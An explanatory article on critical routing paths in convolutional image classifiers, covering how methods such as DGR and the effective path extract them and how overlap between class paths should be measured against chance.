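# Stability and class-specificity of critical routing paths in convolutional networks

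## What is a critical routing path, and what could make it class-specific?

A critical routing path is a small set of channels or neurons in an image classifier that an extraction method identifies as responsible for the classifier's answer. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A typical classifier has thousands of channels, but a researcher can switch most of them off for any one photograph and still get the same answer. The channels left on make up the path for that photograph.

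Since 2018 several groups have made the stronger claim that each class of image (cats, airliners, coffee mugs) has its own path. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018) described the paths of different classes as almost exclusive and proposed cutting a large network down to a small one for each class. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) used a similar observation to build a security tool that raises an alarm when an image's path does not resemble the usual path of the class the network predicts. This tends to happen with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to provoke a wrong answer. If each class does have its own path, that path is a clue to how the network tells the class from the rest. Otherwise, the reported differences may be due more to the extraction method or to chance in a single training run. Most of the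 direct measurements date from 2018 to 2023 and come from networks that are small or old by present standards.

### Channels, ReLUs and active units

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has a number of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. A filter slides across the layer's input, and at each position it multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. For example, a filter in the first layer with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces a large sum at an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right, and a sum near zero on a blank wall. The map that one filter produces is called a channel, and the channels of one layer are the input to the next. The last layer has one unit per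 class, and the network predicts the class whose unit has the highest value.

Before the sums reach the next layer, they pass through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active on a picture if its value after this step is above zero, and inactive if it is zero. The set of active units changes from picture to picture. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, call an inactive unit "dead" and prove that it contributes nothing to the response. They measure contribution by the Shapley value, the average change in the output when the unit is added to every possible combination of the other units in its layer. That average is zero for an inactive unit because adding a zero changes nothing in later layers.

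Methods differ in what they treat as a unit. Some keep or drop whole channels. Others work with neurons, meaning single positions within a channel's map, or with the connections between neurons.

### Why a path is a set and not a line

Some researchers use "path" to mean a line that runs through one unit in each layer. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, a path takes exactly one neuron from every layer, so a network with w₀, w₁, w₂ … neurons in its layers has w₀ × w₁ × w₂ × … possible paths. VGG-16, a network used in much of this literature, has 13 convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels each, 4,224 in all. Counting each channel as one unit gives about 2 × 10³¹ possible paths through those layers.

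Most extraction methods keep several units per layer, and what they return is a sub-network. Khakzar and colleagues define their "pathway" accordingly, as a union of lines that connect input to output. Keep only three channels in each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and the set already contains 3¹³ lines, some 1.6 million. No single one of them produces the answer, because every unit adds up what arrives from many units below it. It therefore makes sense to compare the sets. (The word has yet another sense in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024), where it stands for the route of one pixel through all 5,696 feature maps of VGG-16, pooling layers included.)

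### Learning which channels to keep

An input image's path is the set of units that a method marks for that image. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) find this path by optimisation in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. Their method, Distillation Guided Routing (DGR), is named after knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

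DGR takes a finished network and a single image, and leaves the network's weights alone. To every output channel it attaches a gate λ, a non-negative number that multiplies the whole channel. A gate at 1 leaves the channel as it was and a gate at 0 silences it. Without gates the network assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … to its classes; with gates it assigns q₁, q₂, … instead. DGR looks for the gates that minimise

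−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ λ, with every λ ≥ 0.

The left-hand sum, over the classes, is the cross-entropy between the original prediction and the gated one, and it is lowest when the two agree. The right-hand sum, over all the gates, penalizes each open gate with a weight γ, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.05. Neither sum uses the photograph's true label, so if the network mistakes a husky for a wolf, DGR searches for the channels responsible for the prediction "wolf".

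All gates start at 1. At that point q equals p, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum and only the penalty on the gates has any effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent lowers every gate to 0.995. From then on, the cross-entropy term counteracts the penalty on any gate whose closing would shift the prediction, while the other gates keep falling. The procedure runs for 30 steps with a momentum of 0.9, so each step carries over nine tenths of the previous one. Assuming the usual form of momentum, these settings imply that a gate with no influence on the prediction reaches zero at the 29th step, so the published run is barely long enough to close it.

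After each step, DGR clips the gates to the range from 0 to 10. The range extends above 1 because the remaining channels may need to be amplified to make up for the silenced ones. DGR also checks whether the gated network still ranks the same class first, and it keeps the gates from the passing step with the lowest loss. If no step passes, it resets every gate to 1, so the "path" for that image is the entire network.

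Wang and colleagues applied this method to VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. On average, 13.51% of the channels stayed in the path. The accuracy of the top answer was 70.79% both with and without gates, because the rule forbids any change in the top answer. Two simpler procedures followed the same rule. In each round they removed the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest magnitude, and they stopped when the answer changed. Both retained about 89%. Paths that keep the same answer can therefore differ greatly in size, depending on the search method.

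DGR outputs a list of about 4,000 gate values, and Wang and colleagues prefer to work with this list because it gives each channel a weight. To get a set of channels instead, one picks a cut-off and keeps the channels whose gate values are above it. With a cut-off of zero, channels with gate values of 0.1 and 1.2 count the same.

Khakzar and colleagues pointed out that silencing one neuron can activate another. Suppose a neuron receives 2a − 3b, and a and b are both 1. The sum is −1, so the ReLU returns zero and the neuron is inactive. If the gate on b is closed, the sum is 2 and the neuron becomes active, so it may end up in the path although it contributed nothing to the original answer. Khakzar and colleagues examined the top 10% of neurons that DGR selected in VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that about 8% of them had been inactive in the intact network. That share is too small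 to discredit the method, and they grant that its paths still roughly contain the critical neurons. But a DGR path describes a sub-network that gives the same answer as the original network, which may have reached that answer somewhat differently.

### Tracing back from the answer

The effective path, a method from 2019, needs no optimisation. It traces the original computation backwards from the output to identify what contributed to that output. Gan and colleagues describe the procedure compactly and call it the "activation path".

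The trace begins at the predicted class's unit in the last layer. This unit's value is a sum of contributions, each an input's value multiplied by the weight on its connection. The method ranks the contributions and keeps the smallest set of inputs that together supply at least a share θ, called the coverage threshold, of the unit's value.

Suppose four inputs contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to a unit of value 10. With θ = 0.5 the method must cover 5, so it keeps only the largest input. With θ = 0.8 it must cover 8, so it keeps the two largest. With θ = 0.9 it must cover 9, so it keeps three, choosing arbitrarily between the two inputs that contribute 1 each.

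The method then repeats the step one layer down, treating each input it kept as a unit to account for. In the example with θ = 0.8, if the four weights into the top unit are all 1, the two kept inputs, A and B, have the values 5 and 3. The weights one layer further down differ between connections, so the same unit can contribute different amounts to A and B. Suppose A receives 4 from a unit p and 1 from a unit q. The threshold for A is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so p is enough. B receives 1 from p and 2 from q, and its threshold is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so both are kept. The path in this layer is the union of the two selections, p and q, with p counted only once. In a convolutional layer, the same rule applies to the patch of the input that the filter covers at that position. The recursion ends at the first layer.

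The threshold θ applies to each step separately. When all contributions are positive, a θ of 0.8 guarantees 80% of the class unit's value one layer down, 64% two layers down, and less with each further layer.

The method selects inputs by their contribution rather than their own value. In Gan and colleagues' example, with θ = 0.6 and a unit of value 0.46, it keeps one input of value 1.0 and another of only 0.1 because they supply the largest products, which sum to 0.3, about 65% of the total. An inactive unit contributes zero and so never enters a minimal set, which makes the effective path cleaner than DGR in this respect. Gan and colleagues report that, even with θ = 0.9, the sets generally contain less than 5% of a network's neurons.

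Khakzar and colleagues propose a simpler alternative called contribution ranking. It scores each neuron by an estimate of how much the output would change without it. The estimate that takes the least computation is the neuron's value times the gradient of the output with respect to that value. The method then ranks all neurons in the network together and keeps a fixed share from the top, such as 10%.

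### From one image to a class

All three methods describe one image at a time. A class path combines the paths of many images of one class into one set. Gan and colleagues include every unit that occurs in the path of at least one correctly classified training image. A stricter rule includes a unit only if it is critical in some minimum share of the images. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations into local ones for a single input, semi-local ones for a group of similar inputs, and global ones for a whole network. An image path is a local explanation, and a class path is semi-local.

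Two well-known constructions yield a set of units per class without using image paths, so their results do not describe image paths. Yu and colleagues use averages over a class. For each filter in the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16, they multiply its mean activation on the class by its influence on the class's output, and keep the top 10%. They keep every filter in the lower layers, so any two class sets are identical there, and "almost exclusive" can describe only the upper layers.

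The other construction derives from DGR. *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019) learns one set of gates per class, using 1,000 images of that class and an equal number from all the others. The sub-network has to match the full network's prediction of whether each image belongs to the class. Because the objective includes this contrast with other classes, we should expect the resulting sets to differ.

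There is still good reason to expect class differences, even from a method that is not designed to find them. Filters in low layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every kind of picture, while filters in higher layers respond to more specific features. Yu and colleagues checked this in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, by computing each filter's mean activation for every class and then the spread of those ten means. The spread grew towards the higher layers. In the layer they examined most closely, the three filters that mattered most for cats influenced the cat output far more than the output for any other class. If a few filters carry most of the evidence for a class, a method that looks for critical units should find them.

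However, two images of the same class, such as a close-up of a dog's face and a distant dog running on a beach, may have little in common except the label. *NeuCEPT* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that a network can arrive at the same label by different mechanisms, each with its own critical neurons. If so, a class would have several paths, and a single path for the whole class would be a mixture that fits none of its images well.

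### Four things that can vary

Two paths may differ because of the image, the extraction settings, the method of combining images, or the training run. A comparison isolates the effect of one of these only if it holds the other three constant, which published comparisons do not always do.

The simplest case is when only the image changes. If two photographs are given to the same network, with the same method and the same θ, any difference between their paths comes from the photographs. They may belong to different classes, or they may both show the same cat.

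Extraction settings include the choice of method, the coverage threshold θ, the penalty γ, the number of steps and the starting values of the gates. They also include implementation choices. One version of Gan and colleagues' trace runs forwards and selects the largest outputs of each layer as soon as the network has computed them, so the predicted class has no role in the selection. Another version compares each contribution with a fixed number instead of a share. DGR and the effective path give the same result every time on the same image, apart from ties and rounding, but Zhao and colleagues search by random mutation. They start from an arbitrary path through the network, swap one neuron at a time, and keep the swap if the new path separates normal inputs from anomalous ones better. Two searches on the same network can find different paths, so they collect several for each class.

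The method for combining image paths matters only for class paths. A class path built from a hundred image paths is larger if it includes every unit that appears in at least one of them than if it includes only the units that appear in most of them.

A critical path may also depend on the training run. Two networks with the same design and training data still start from different random weights and are trained on the images in a different order. Their channel numbers don't correspond either, because swapping channels 17 and 40 of a layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change what a network computes. To check whether two networks have the same path for cats, one must first match their channels by how they respond to the same images.

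### Class-specificity and stability

Paths are class-specific if images of the same class share more of their path than images of different classes do, by a margin greater than chance and sampling can explain. Some overlap is expected by chance, since any two sets that each take up a large part of a layer will share some units. Class paths also vary with the images sampled, so even two batches of cat pictures do not give quite the same path. Sharing is usually measured with the Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

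Stability is the degree to which a path, or a conclusion drawn from it, stays the same when one stated factor changes. The term means little without a stated factor, because a path may stay identical when the image changes but differ greatly when θ changes.

Stability and class-specificity do not imply each other. In a layer of four channels, for example, the first two might detect edges and supply nearly everything that the layers above use, whatever the image. Every image of a cat or a dog would then have the path {1, 2}. If we retrained the network and matched its channels to the original ones, we would find the same two edge detectors on the path. The path would be completely stable across images and training runs, but it would contain no information about the class.

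The reverse can happen with the contributions from the earlier example. Suppose channels 1 to 4 contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to the "cat" unit on every cat picture, and 3, 5, 1 and 1 to the "dog" unit on every dog picture. With θ = 0.5, all cats have the path {1} and all dogs have {2}, so the two classes share no channels in this layer. Raising θ to 0.8 gives both classes the path {1, 2}, which removes the class difference even though the network and the pictures are unchanged.

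A class's path can also be unstable, changing from one training run to the next, even if different classes have separate paths in every run. Suppose one run produces a network that recognises cats by their ears and dogs by their snouts, and a second run produces one that recognises cats by their fur and dogs by their eyes. The two classes have separate paths within each network, but no pairing of channels between the networks will make the cat paths match, because the first network's ear detector has no counterpart in the second network's cat path.

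## How is overlap between paths measured, and how much arises by chance?

The obvious way to compare two paths from one network is to count the units they share. This count means little until it is normalized, and the choice of divisor determines what the result measures.

Jaccard similarity is the number of units two paths share divided by the number of different units in the two paths combined. Two paths of 30 units that share 20 contain 40 different units, so they score 20/40 = 0.5. Identical paths score 1, and paths with no units in common score 0.

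In the example, a score of 0.5 means that each path shares two thirds of its units with the other, not half. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) introduced the effective path in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*. They found an average score of about 0.5 between the class paths of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, and concluded that two classes have about 50% of their paths in common and 50% distinct. That is right for the two paths combined, but if they are equally large, only about a third of each path's connections are distinct.

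Jaccard similarity also falls when two paths differ in size. A path of 10 units that lies entirely inside a path of 200 scores only 10/200 = 0.05. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, a 2010 survey, lists two related indices that reduce this effect. The Dice index divides twice the number of shared units by the sum of the two path sizes. The Ochiai index takes the fraction of each path's units that also appear in the other, and computes the geometric mean of the two fractions. When the paths are the same size, these fractions are equal and both indices give that same value, which is two thirds in the earlier example.

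### Containment of an image path in a class path

The size problem is acute when one path belongs to a single image and the other to a whole class. Qiu and colleagues note that the Jaccard similarity would then be close to zero, because the class path is so much larger. They use containment instead, which is the fraction of the image path's connections that also lie in the class path. Gan and colleagues likewise compute a similarity from the units that the two paths share, then pass it to a trained classifier that detects adversarial images.

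For LeNet and MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, Qiu and colleagues found that almost every normal test image has a containment of 1 in the path of its predicted class. This result is close to inevitable, even though the test images were not used to build the class paths. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and the class path includes every connection that is critical in at least one correctly classified image. If a connection is critical, at random, in one of every thousand images of a class, the probability that it is never critical in 6,000 images is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%. So even connections that are very rarely critical end up in the class path, and a new image is unlikely to use one that is missing.

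High containment would therefore occur even if the digits had no paths of their own. A control should measure how much of the same image path lies in the class paths of the other nine digits, leaving out the last layer, where the trace starts from a different unit for each class. If the path of a "3" lies 99% inside the class path for 3 and 97% inside the class path for 8, the 99% is almost no evidence that threes have a path of their own. We should expect containment in the other digits' paths to be high too. If two class paths are equal in size and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, each contains two thirds of the other, and an image path probably consists largely of the more common connections, which are more likely to be in both.

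Qiu and colleagues compare normal images with adversarial ones, whose containment in the predicted class's path is mostly below 1. They also start a second trace from the class that the network ranks second and compare it with that class's path. On AlexNet, a larger network for photographs, normal images score lower on this second comparison than adversarial images. The second comparison changes both the starting point of the trace and the class path, so its result can't replace the control. It does show that containment can drop and that an attack changes the path.

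### Correlation and clustering of gate values

Wang and colleagues compare the gate values from Distillation Guided Routing (DGR) directly, without turning them into sets. In one test, they altered a photograph of a tabby cat until VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel. At each layer, they correlated the altered image's gates with those of the original and with those of 50 car wheel images. In the higher layers, the altered image's gates became less like the original's and more like those of the car wheels. When the target was "tiger cat", a class much closer to the tabby, they saw hardly any difference.

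A correlation near 1 means that the same channels tend to have the high gates in both lists, and unrelated lists have a correlation near 0 however many gates are open. But a few large gates can dominate the correlation. Suppose a layer has ten channels and two images both have a gate of 8 on channel 1. The first image also has gates of 1 on channels 2 to 4, the second has gates of 1 on channels 5 to 7, and all other gates are 0. The correlation is 0.95, although the two paths share only one channel out of seven, a Jaccard similarity of 0.14. A channel with a high gate on every image, regardless of class, also raises the correlation. The correlation between two cat images is therefore informative only when compared with the correlation between images of different classes, such as a cat and a car wheel.

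Wang and colleagues also clustered images by their gates, without using the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the classes. They used three scores from Rosenberg and Hirschberg's *V-Measure* (2007). Homogeneity (h) is the share of the uncertainty about an image's class that is removed by knowing its cluster, and it reaches 1 when every cluster contains a single class. Completeness (c) is the share of the uncertainty about an image's cluster that is removed by knowing its class, and it reaches 1 when all images of a class are in one cluster. The V-measure is their harmonic mean, 2hc/(h + c). In VGG-16, all three scores rose towards the higher layers, on a plot that runs from 0.4 to 0.8.

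Even random clusters can score well on these measures when there are many classes with few images each. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If we assign all 50,000 images at random to 1,000 clusters, each cluster holds about 50 images, nearly all from different classes. Knowing the cluster narrows the candidates from 1,000 classes to about 50, which leaves log 50 / log 1000, or 57%, of the uncertainty. Homogeneity is therefore about 0.43. Giving every image its own cluster scores even higher, with a homogeneity of 1, a completeness of 0.64 and a V-measure of 0.78. If Wang and colleagues clustered the full set into 1,000 groups, a score of 0.45 in a low layer is close to what random clusters would get. The rise from layer to layer is better evidence than any single value, since the images and their labels are the same in every layer.

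A perfect clustering score would not show that classes use separate paths. If every cat image had a gate of 0.9 on some channel and every dog image had 1.1, with all other gates equal, a clustering method could separate the two classes completely even though their sets of open channels were identical.

### What two random paths share

Suppose a network has a large pool of units, and each unit enters each of two paths independently with probability p, which is then the density of both paths. A unit is in both paths with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing the first by the second gives the Jaccard similarity to expect by chance:

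p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

If two paths of density p are chosen independently at random, their expected Jaccard overlap is p / (2 − p), or about p / 2 when the paths are sparse. The expected overlap is 0.05 at p = 0.1, 0.33 at p = 0.5, and 0.82 at p = 0.9. If the paths have different densities p and q, it is pq / (p + q − pq), and the expected fraction of the first path contained in the second is q.

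Wang and colleagues' published densities for three networks show how much this matters. The table compares DGR with their greedy channel pruning. The chance values are calculated from the formula.

| Network | DGR density | Chance Jaccard | Pruning density | Chance Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 0.13 | 88.13% | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 0.07 | 88.77% | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 0.06 | 72.32% | 0.57 |

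A Jaccard similarity of 0.5 in VGG-16 would be about seven times the chance value for DGR paths but well below the chance value for pruned paths.

Density also depends on the kind of unit counted. In a convolutional layer, many connections share one weight. Qiu and colleagues count a weight as part of the path if any of its connections is in the path, and in ResNet-50 they find a higher density for weights than for connections. The same traces will therefore overlap more by chance when compared by weights than by connections.

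### Which pool should the random paths come from?

Qiu and colleagues merged the effective paths of all MNIST training images, with θ = 0.5, and found that the merged path contains 13.8% of LeNet's connections. Each digit's class path is part of this merged path, so it can't be denser. The overlap expected by chance between two class paths is therefore at most 0.138 / 1.862, or about 0.07.

The reported average overlap between class paths, about 0.5, is seven times what random draws from the whole network would give. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless call it low and cite it as evidence of "path specialization", meaning that different classes use distinctive parts of the network.

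But the whole network is a questionable pool because it includes connections that no digit could use. MNIST digits have a black margin, for example, and if black is coded as zero, the connections from the margin contribute nothing and never enter a path. Their absence from every class path makes any two paths look similar for a reason unrelated to how the network tells digits apart.

We can instead draw the random paths from the 13.8% of connections that at least one digit uses. If each class path contains a share s of this pool, the overlap expected by chance is s / (2 − s). If s were two thirds, each class path would contain about 9.2% of LeNet's connections, and random selection from the pool would produce an average overlap of 0.5.

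We cannot determine s from the size of the merged path alone, but the average similarity narrows it down. Suppose all ten class paths have the same size k and every pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, so every pair shares 2k/3 connections. Two extreme arrangements satisfy these conditions.

In one case, all ten digits share a core of 2k/3 connections, and each digit adds k/3 connections that no other digit uses. The pool then has 2k/3 + 10k/3 = 4k connections, so each digit uses a fraction s = 0.25 of it, and the chance overlap is 0.14. The observed overlap of 0.5 is far above chance, even though five sixths of the connections in the pool are each used by only one digit.

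In the other arrangement, every connection serves exactly seven of the ten digits. The pool has 10k/7 connections, s is 0.7, and the overlap expected by chance is 0.54. The observed overlap of 0.5 is slightly below that, and no connection belongs to only one digit.

So the same average of 0.5 can occur whether every digit has a private branch or there are no private connections at all. Distinguishing these cases requires counting how many digits use each connection. Whether the overlap is "low" also depends on the pool of connections used for comparison. The whole network is the right pool for testing whether all classes rely on the same small part of it, and the used connections are the right pool for testing whether the classes divide that part among themselves.

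### Why one score for the whole network misleads

Path density usually varies from layer to layer. Qiu and colleagues found that it was much higher in LeNet's first convolutional layer than in the layers after it. In ResNet-50, path density was higher in the first two layers than in most others. It was also higher in the layers just before a skip connection, a shortcut that carries values past several layers.

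A Jaccard similarity computed over the whole network can obscure differences in layers that contribute few units to the paths. For example, in a network with 1,000 units in its first layer and 200 in its second, suppose the cat path and the dog path contain the same 900 units in the first layer. In the second layer, each contains 20 units, with none in common. The paths share 900 of the 940 units that appear in either one, so their similarity is 0.96 for the whole network, although it is 1 for the first layer and 0 for the second.

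The estimate of chance overlap has the same problem. Each path has 920 of the 1,200 units, a density of 77%, for which the formula gives a chance value of 0.62. But two random paths that keep the layers' separate densities, 90% and 10%, will share about 810 units in the first layer and 2 in the second, out of about 1,028 units in at least one path, for a similarity of 0.79. A researcher who compared 0.79 with 0.62 would wrongly conclude that these random paths share structure.

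Both difficulties disappear if each layer has its own score and its own chance value. Wang and colleagues compute their correlations and clustering scores this way, and Qiu and colleagues compute containment per layer for their deeper networks. For LeNet, however, Qiu and colleagues pool the connections of all layers, so their average of 0.5 may be partly due to the dense first layer.

### Indices that subtract chance

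Statisticians met the same problem in feature selection, the task of choosing a small set of useful variables from a large number of candidates. A selection procedure is more trustworthy if it chooses much the same variables when it runs on a different sample of the data, so they needed a way to compare the chosen sets. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), proposed to subtract the overlap expected by chance and to rescale the result so that identical sets score 1. For two sets of k units from a pool of n, with r units in common, random selection gives an expected overlap of k²/n, and the index is

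(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)).

On Kuncheva's index, random sets score about 0 and sets that overlap less than random ones score below 0. Kuncheva tested this on ten random orderings of ten features, comparing the first k features of each. Her index stayed near 0 for every k, while Jaccard similarity rose as the sets grew.

For LeNet, a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 between class paths of equal size means r = 2k/3. If each path has density p in the chosen pool, the index is (2/3 − p) / (1 − p). The table gives its value for the two extreme arrangements and the random one.

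| How the ten digits share connections | Share of used connections in each class path | Index, whole network | Index, used connections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common core plus private branches | 25% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Random selection | 67% | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Every connection serves seven digits | 70% | 0.63 | −0.11 |

The index hardly differs between the three cases when the pool is the whole network, but it ranges from a substantial excess over chance to a small deficit when the pool is the used connections. Researchers who correct for chance must still choose a pool, although the formula at least requires them to state its size, n.

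Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size, but real paths vary in size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures and found that Jaccard similarity has every property they wanted except a correction for chance. Their measure handles any number of sets of any size. It calculates how much each unit's membership varies across the sets, then compares the average variance with the variance under random selection. When all sets have the same size, it equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. They borrow a scale from research on agreement between human raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. On that scale, LeNet's class paths would show "intermediate to good" agreement in the whole network, and possibly poor agreement among the connections in use.

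If every gate is 0 or 1 and both paths have the same size, Pearson's correlation coefficient equals Kuncheva's index. This is consistent with Nogueira and Brown's (2016) finding, in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, that Pearson's correlation has all the properties they required of a stability measure.

All these corrections assume that every set of a given size is equally likely. In a trained network, some channels are active on nearly every image and others on hardly any, so even the paths of a cat image and an airliner image will share more units than random sets do. A score above zero shows that the paths are not random, but class-specificity requires that the paths of two cat images share more units than those of a cat and an airliner. Nogueira and colleagues provide a suitable test. One could compute their measure for the paths of 100 cat images and for those of 100 images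 from mixed classes, then check whether the difference exceeds sampling error. The test assumes independent samples, which separately drawn images can satisfy. The ten class paths of a single LeNet are not independent samples, so comparing class paths requires other controls, such as splitting a class's images in half or shuffling the labels.

Jaccard similarity and Kuncheva's index can overstate the difference between paths when a network has near-duplicate units. If two channels detect almost the same edge, and the cat path contains one while the dog path contains the other, both measures count a difference even though the channels are nearly interchangeable. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that give credit for such near-matches. Across all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven artificial features, their results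 differed markedly from those of a measure that ignores similarity between features.

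## How much do the paths of different classes overlap?

Most published figures come from two studies that used the same tracing method, the effective path. In 2019 Qiu and colleagues compared sets of connections in LeNet, and in 2020 Gan and colleagues compared sets of neurons in five larger networks. Both groups built each class path by merging the paths of all correctly classified training images in that class. The average similarity between two class paths ranged from 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the network and dataset.

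| Network and images | Year | Unit | θ | Classes compared | Similarity | Shared part of each path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2019 | connection | 0.5 (default) | all ten digits, average | about 0.5 | 67% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2019 | connection | 0.5 (default) | digit 1 with the others, average | about 0.35 | 52% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2019 | connection | 0.5 (default) | digits 5 and 8 | 0.6 | 75% |
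| AlexNet, ImageNet | 2020 | neuron | 0.5 | ten random classes, average | 0.362 | 53% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2020 | neuron | 0.5 | ten random classes, average | 0.376 | 55% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2020 | neuron | 0.5 (general setting) | average, number of classes not stated | 0.415 | 59% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 2020 | neuron | 0.5 (general setting) | average, number of classes not stated | 0.288 | 45% |
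| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2020 | neuron | 0.5 | all ten classes, average | 0.612 | 76% |
| Network not stated, ImageNet | 2020 | neuron | 0.5 | all 1,000 classes, maximum | 0.44 | 61% |

The last column gives the fraction of one path that also lies in the other, calculated from each score as 2J / (1 + J). This assumes that the score is a Jaccard similarity J and that the two paths are equally large. Qiu and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, but Gan and colleagues give percentages without a formula for comparing two class paths, so the conversion is less certain for their rows. In an experiment on attacks, Gan and colleagues also report a path similarity of 0.0 to 0.34 between the original class and the target class. This is hard to reconcile with the table because the whole range is below their average for AlexNet. They may have used a different measure in that experiment.

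### Distinct paths or shared ones?

Both groups concluded that classes use different parts of the network. Gan and colleagues write that class paths are "significantly different from each other", and their attack detector relies on this difference.

The same figures could also be described as substantial overlap. Two randomly chosen ImageNet classes share about half of their paths in AlexNet, and two CIFAR-10 classes share about three quarters of theirs in ResNet-18. Whether that is a lot depends on two comparisons that neither study reports. The first is with the overlap expected by chance, which requires knowing the density of the class paths. The second is with the overlap between two paths for the same class, each built from different images. If paths built from two sets of cat images had a similarity of only 0.40, for example, a similarity of 0.36 between cat and airliner paths would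 indicate little class-specificity.

Gan and colleagues' overlap scores also vary little between pairs of classes. For AlexNet, the 45 pairs formed by ten classes have an average overlap of 36.2%, a 90th percentile of 36.6% and a maximum of 38.2%. We would see this pattern if most of the overlap came from units that nearly every class uses.

Among the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the most similar pair scores 44%. That is surprisingly low, since ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, some of which most people can't tell apart. Perhaps even two similar breeds have largely separate paths. Two paths built from different photographs may also rarely score much above 44%, even if all the photographs show the same breed.

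The average on CIFAR-10 is much higher, at 61.2%. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between its classes, such as cat and dog, but something else must account for most of the gap, such as the different network or larger class paths. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so 24 of the 45 pairs combine an animal with a vehicle. Even if the other 21 pairs all reached the maximum overlap of 65.1%, the animal-vehicle pairs would have to average about 58% to produce the overall average. The paths of a typical animal class and a typical vehicle class in CIFAR-10 therefore overlap more than those of the most similar pair of classes in ImageNet.

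Path size may also explain the low score of the digit 1 in LeNet, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its unique shape. An image of a 1 has few bright pixels. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, a 2022 study of typical activation patterns, also found that MNIST images of the same digit are much closer to each other for 1 than for the other digits. Merging the paths of similar images adds few new connections, so the path of 1 may be small. If it were half as large as the path of another digit, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 would mean that 78% of it lies inside that other path. Pairs of digits without a 1 have an average similarity of about 0.54, which means that 70% of each path is shared if the two are equally large. The 1 could therefore have the smallest share of connections of its own, despite having the lowest score.

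Containment in both directions would show how much of each path is shared, because it divides the number of shared units by the size of each path separately. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* uses this measure to compare the neurons in the typical activation patterns of the ten digits. Qiu and colleagues report only the symmetric score.

Qiu and colleagues also merged the class paths in ResNet-50 one after another and tracked how much of the network the merged path covered. Coverage rose quickly at first and more slowly after about 50 classes. They link this to the structure of ImageNet, whose classes fall into around 100 basic categories. On their account, the first class from a category adds many new connections, and later classes from it add few.

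However, an early slowdown is not evidence of categories, because any merged set grows more slowly as it fills up. If each class used a random half of all the connections that any class uses, five classes would already cover 97% of them, and the curve would be flat long before the fiftieth class. The continued growth after 50 classes is more informative, because random sharing on this scale can't produce it. Some connections must lie in the paths of only a few classes, although a single image is enough to put a connection in a class's path.

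### Do filters in high layers serve a single class?

A single score for the whole network can hide separate paths in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues looked at each layer of VGG-16 separately and found that clustering scores rose towards the higher layers with both clustering algorithms they tried. They also plotted the DGR gates with t-SNE, which places images with similar gate values close together. The classes became easier to separate from layer to layer, and the gates already partly distinguished them by the tenth of the 13 convolutional layers. The supplementary material shows the same trend for AlexNet and ResNet-50, though the upper layers of AlexNet separate the classes less clearly than those of the deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

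The trend is credible because it appears in three networks. We should also expect it in any good classifier, since the last layer has to separate the classes and the earlier layers prepare for that separation. Because the trend concerns gate values, it does not show how many channels two classes share.

*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) examines the trend in individual neurons. It correlates the class responses of every pair of neurons in a layer and finds that the average correlation falls towards the higher layers, which it interprets as growing specialization. It also distinguishes neurons that respond to a single concept from "multi-faceted" neurons that respond to several, and the proportions of the two kinds vary between layers. Two neurons can have a low correlation even if each responds to several classes, for example if one responds to cats, dogs and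 horses and the other to ships, trucks and cars.

Yu and colleagues make a much stronger claim about VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They write that most neurons in high layers are "mostly activated by a single class", and that the critical paths of different classes are therefore almost exclusive. They support this with three kinds of measurement, none of which counts the filters that two classes share.

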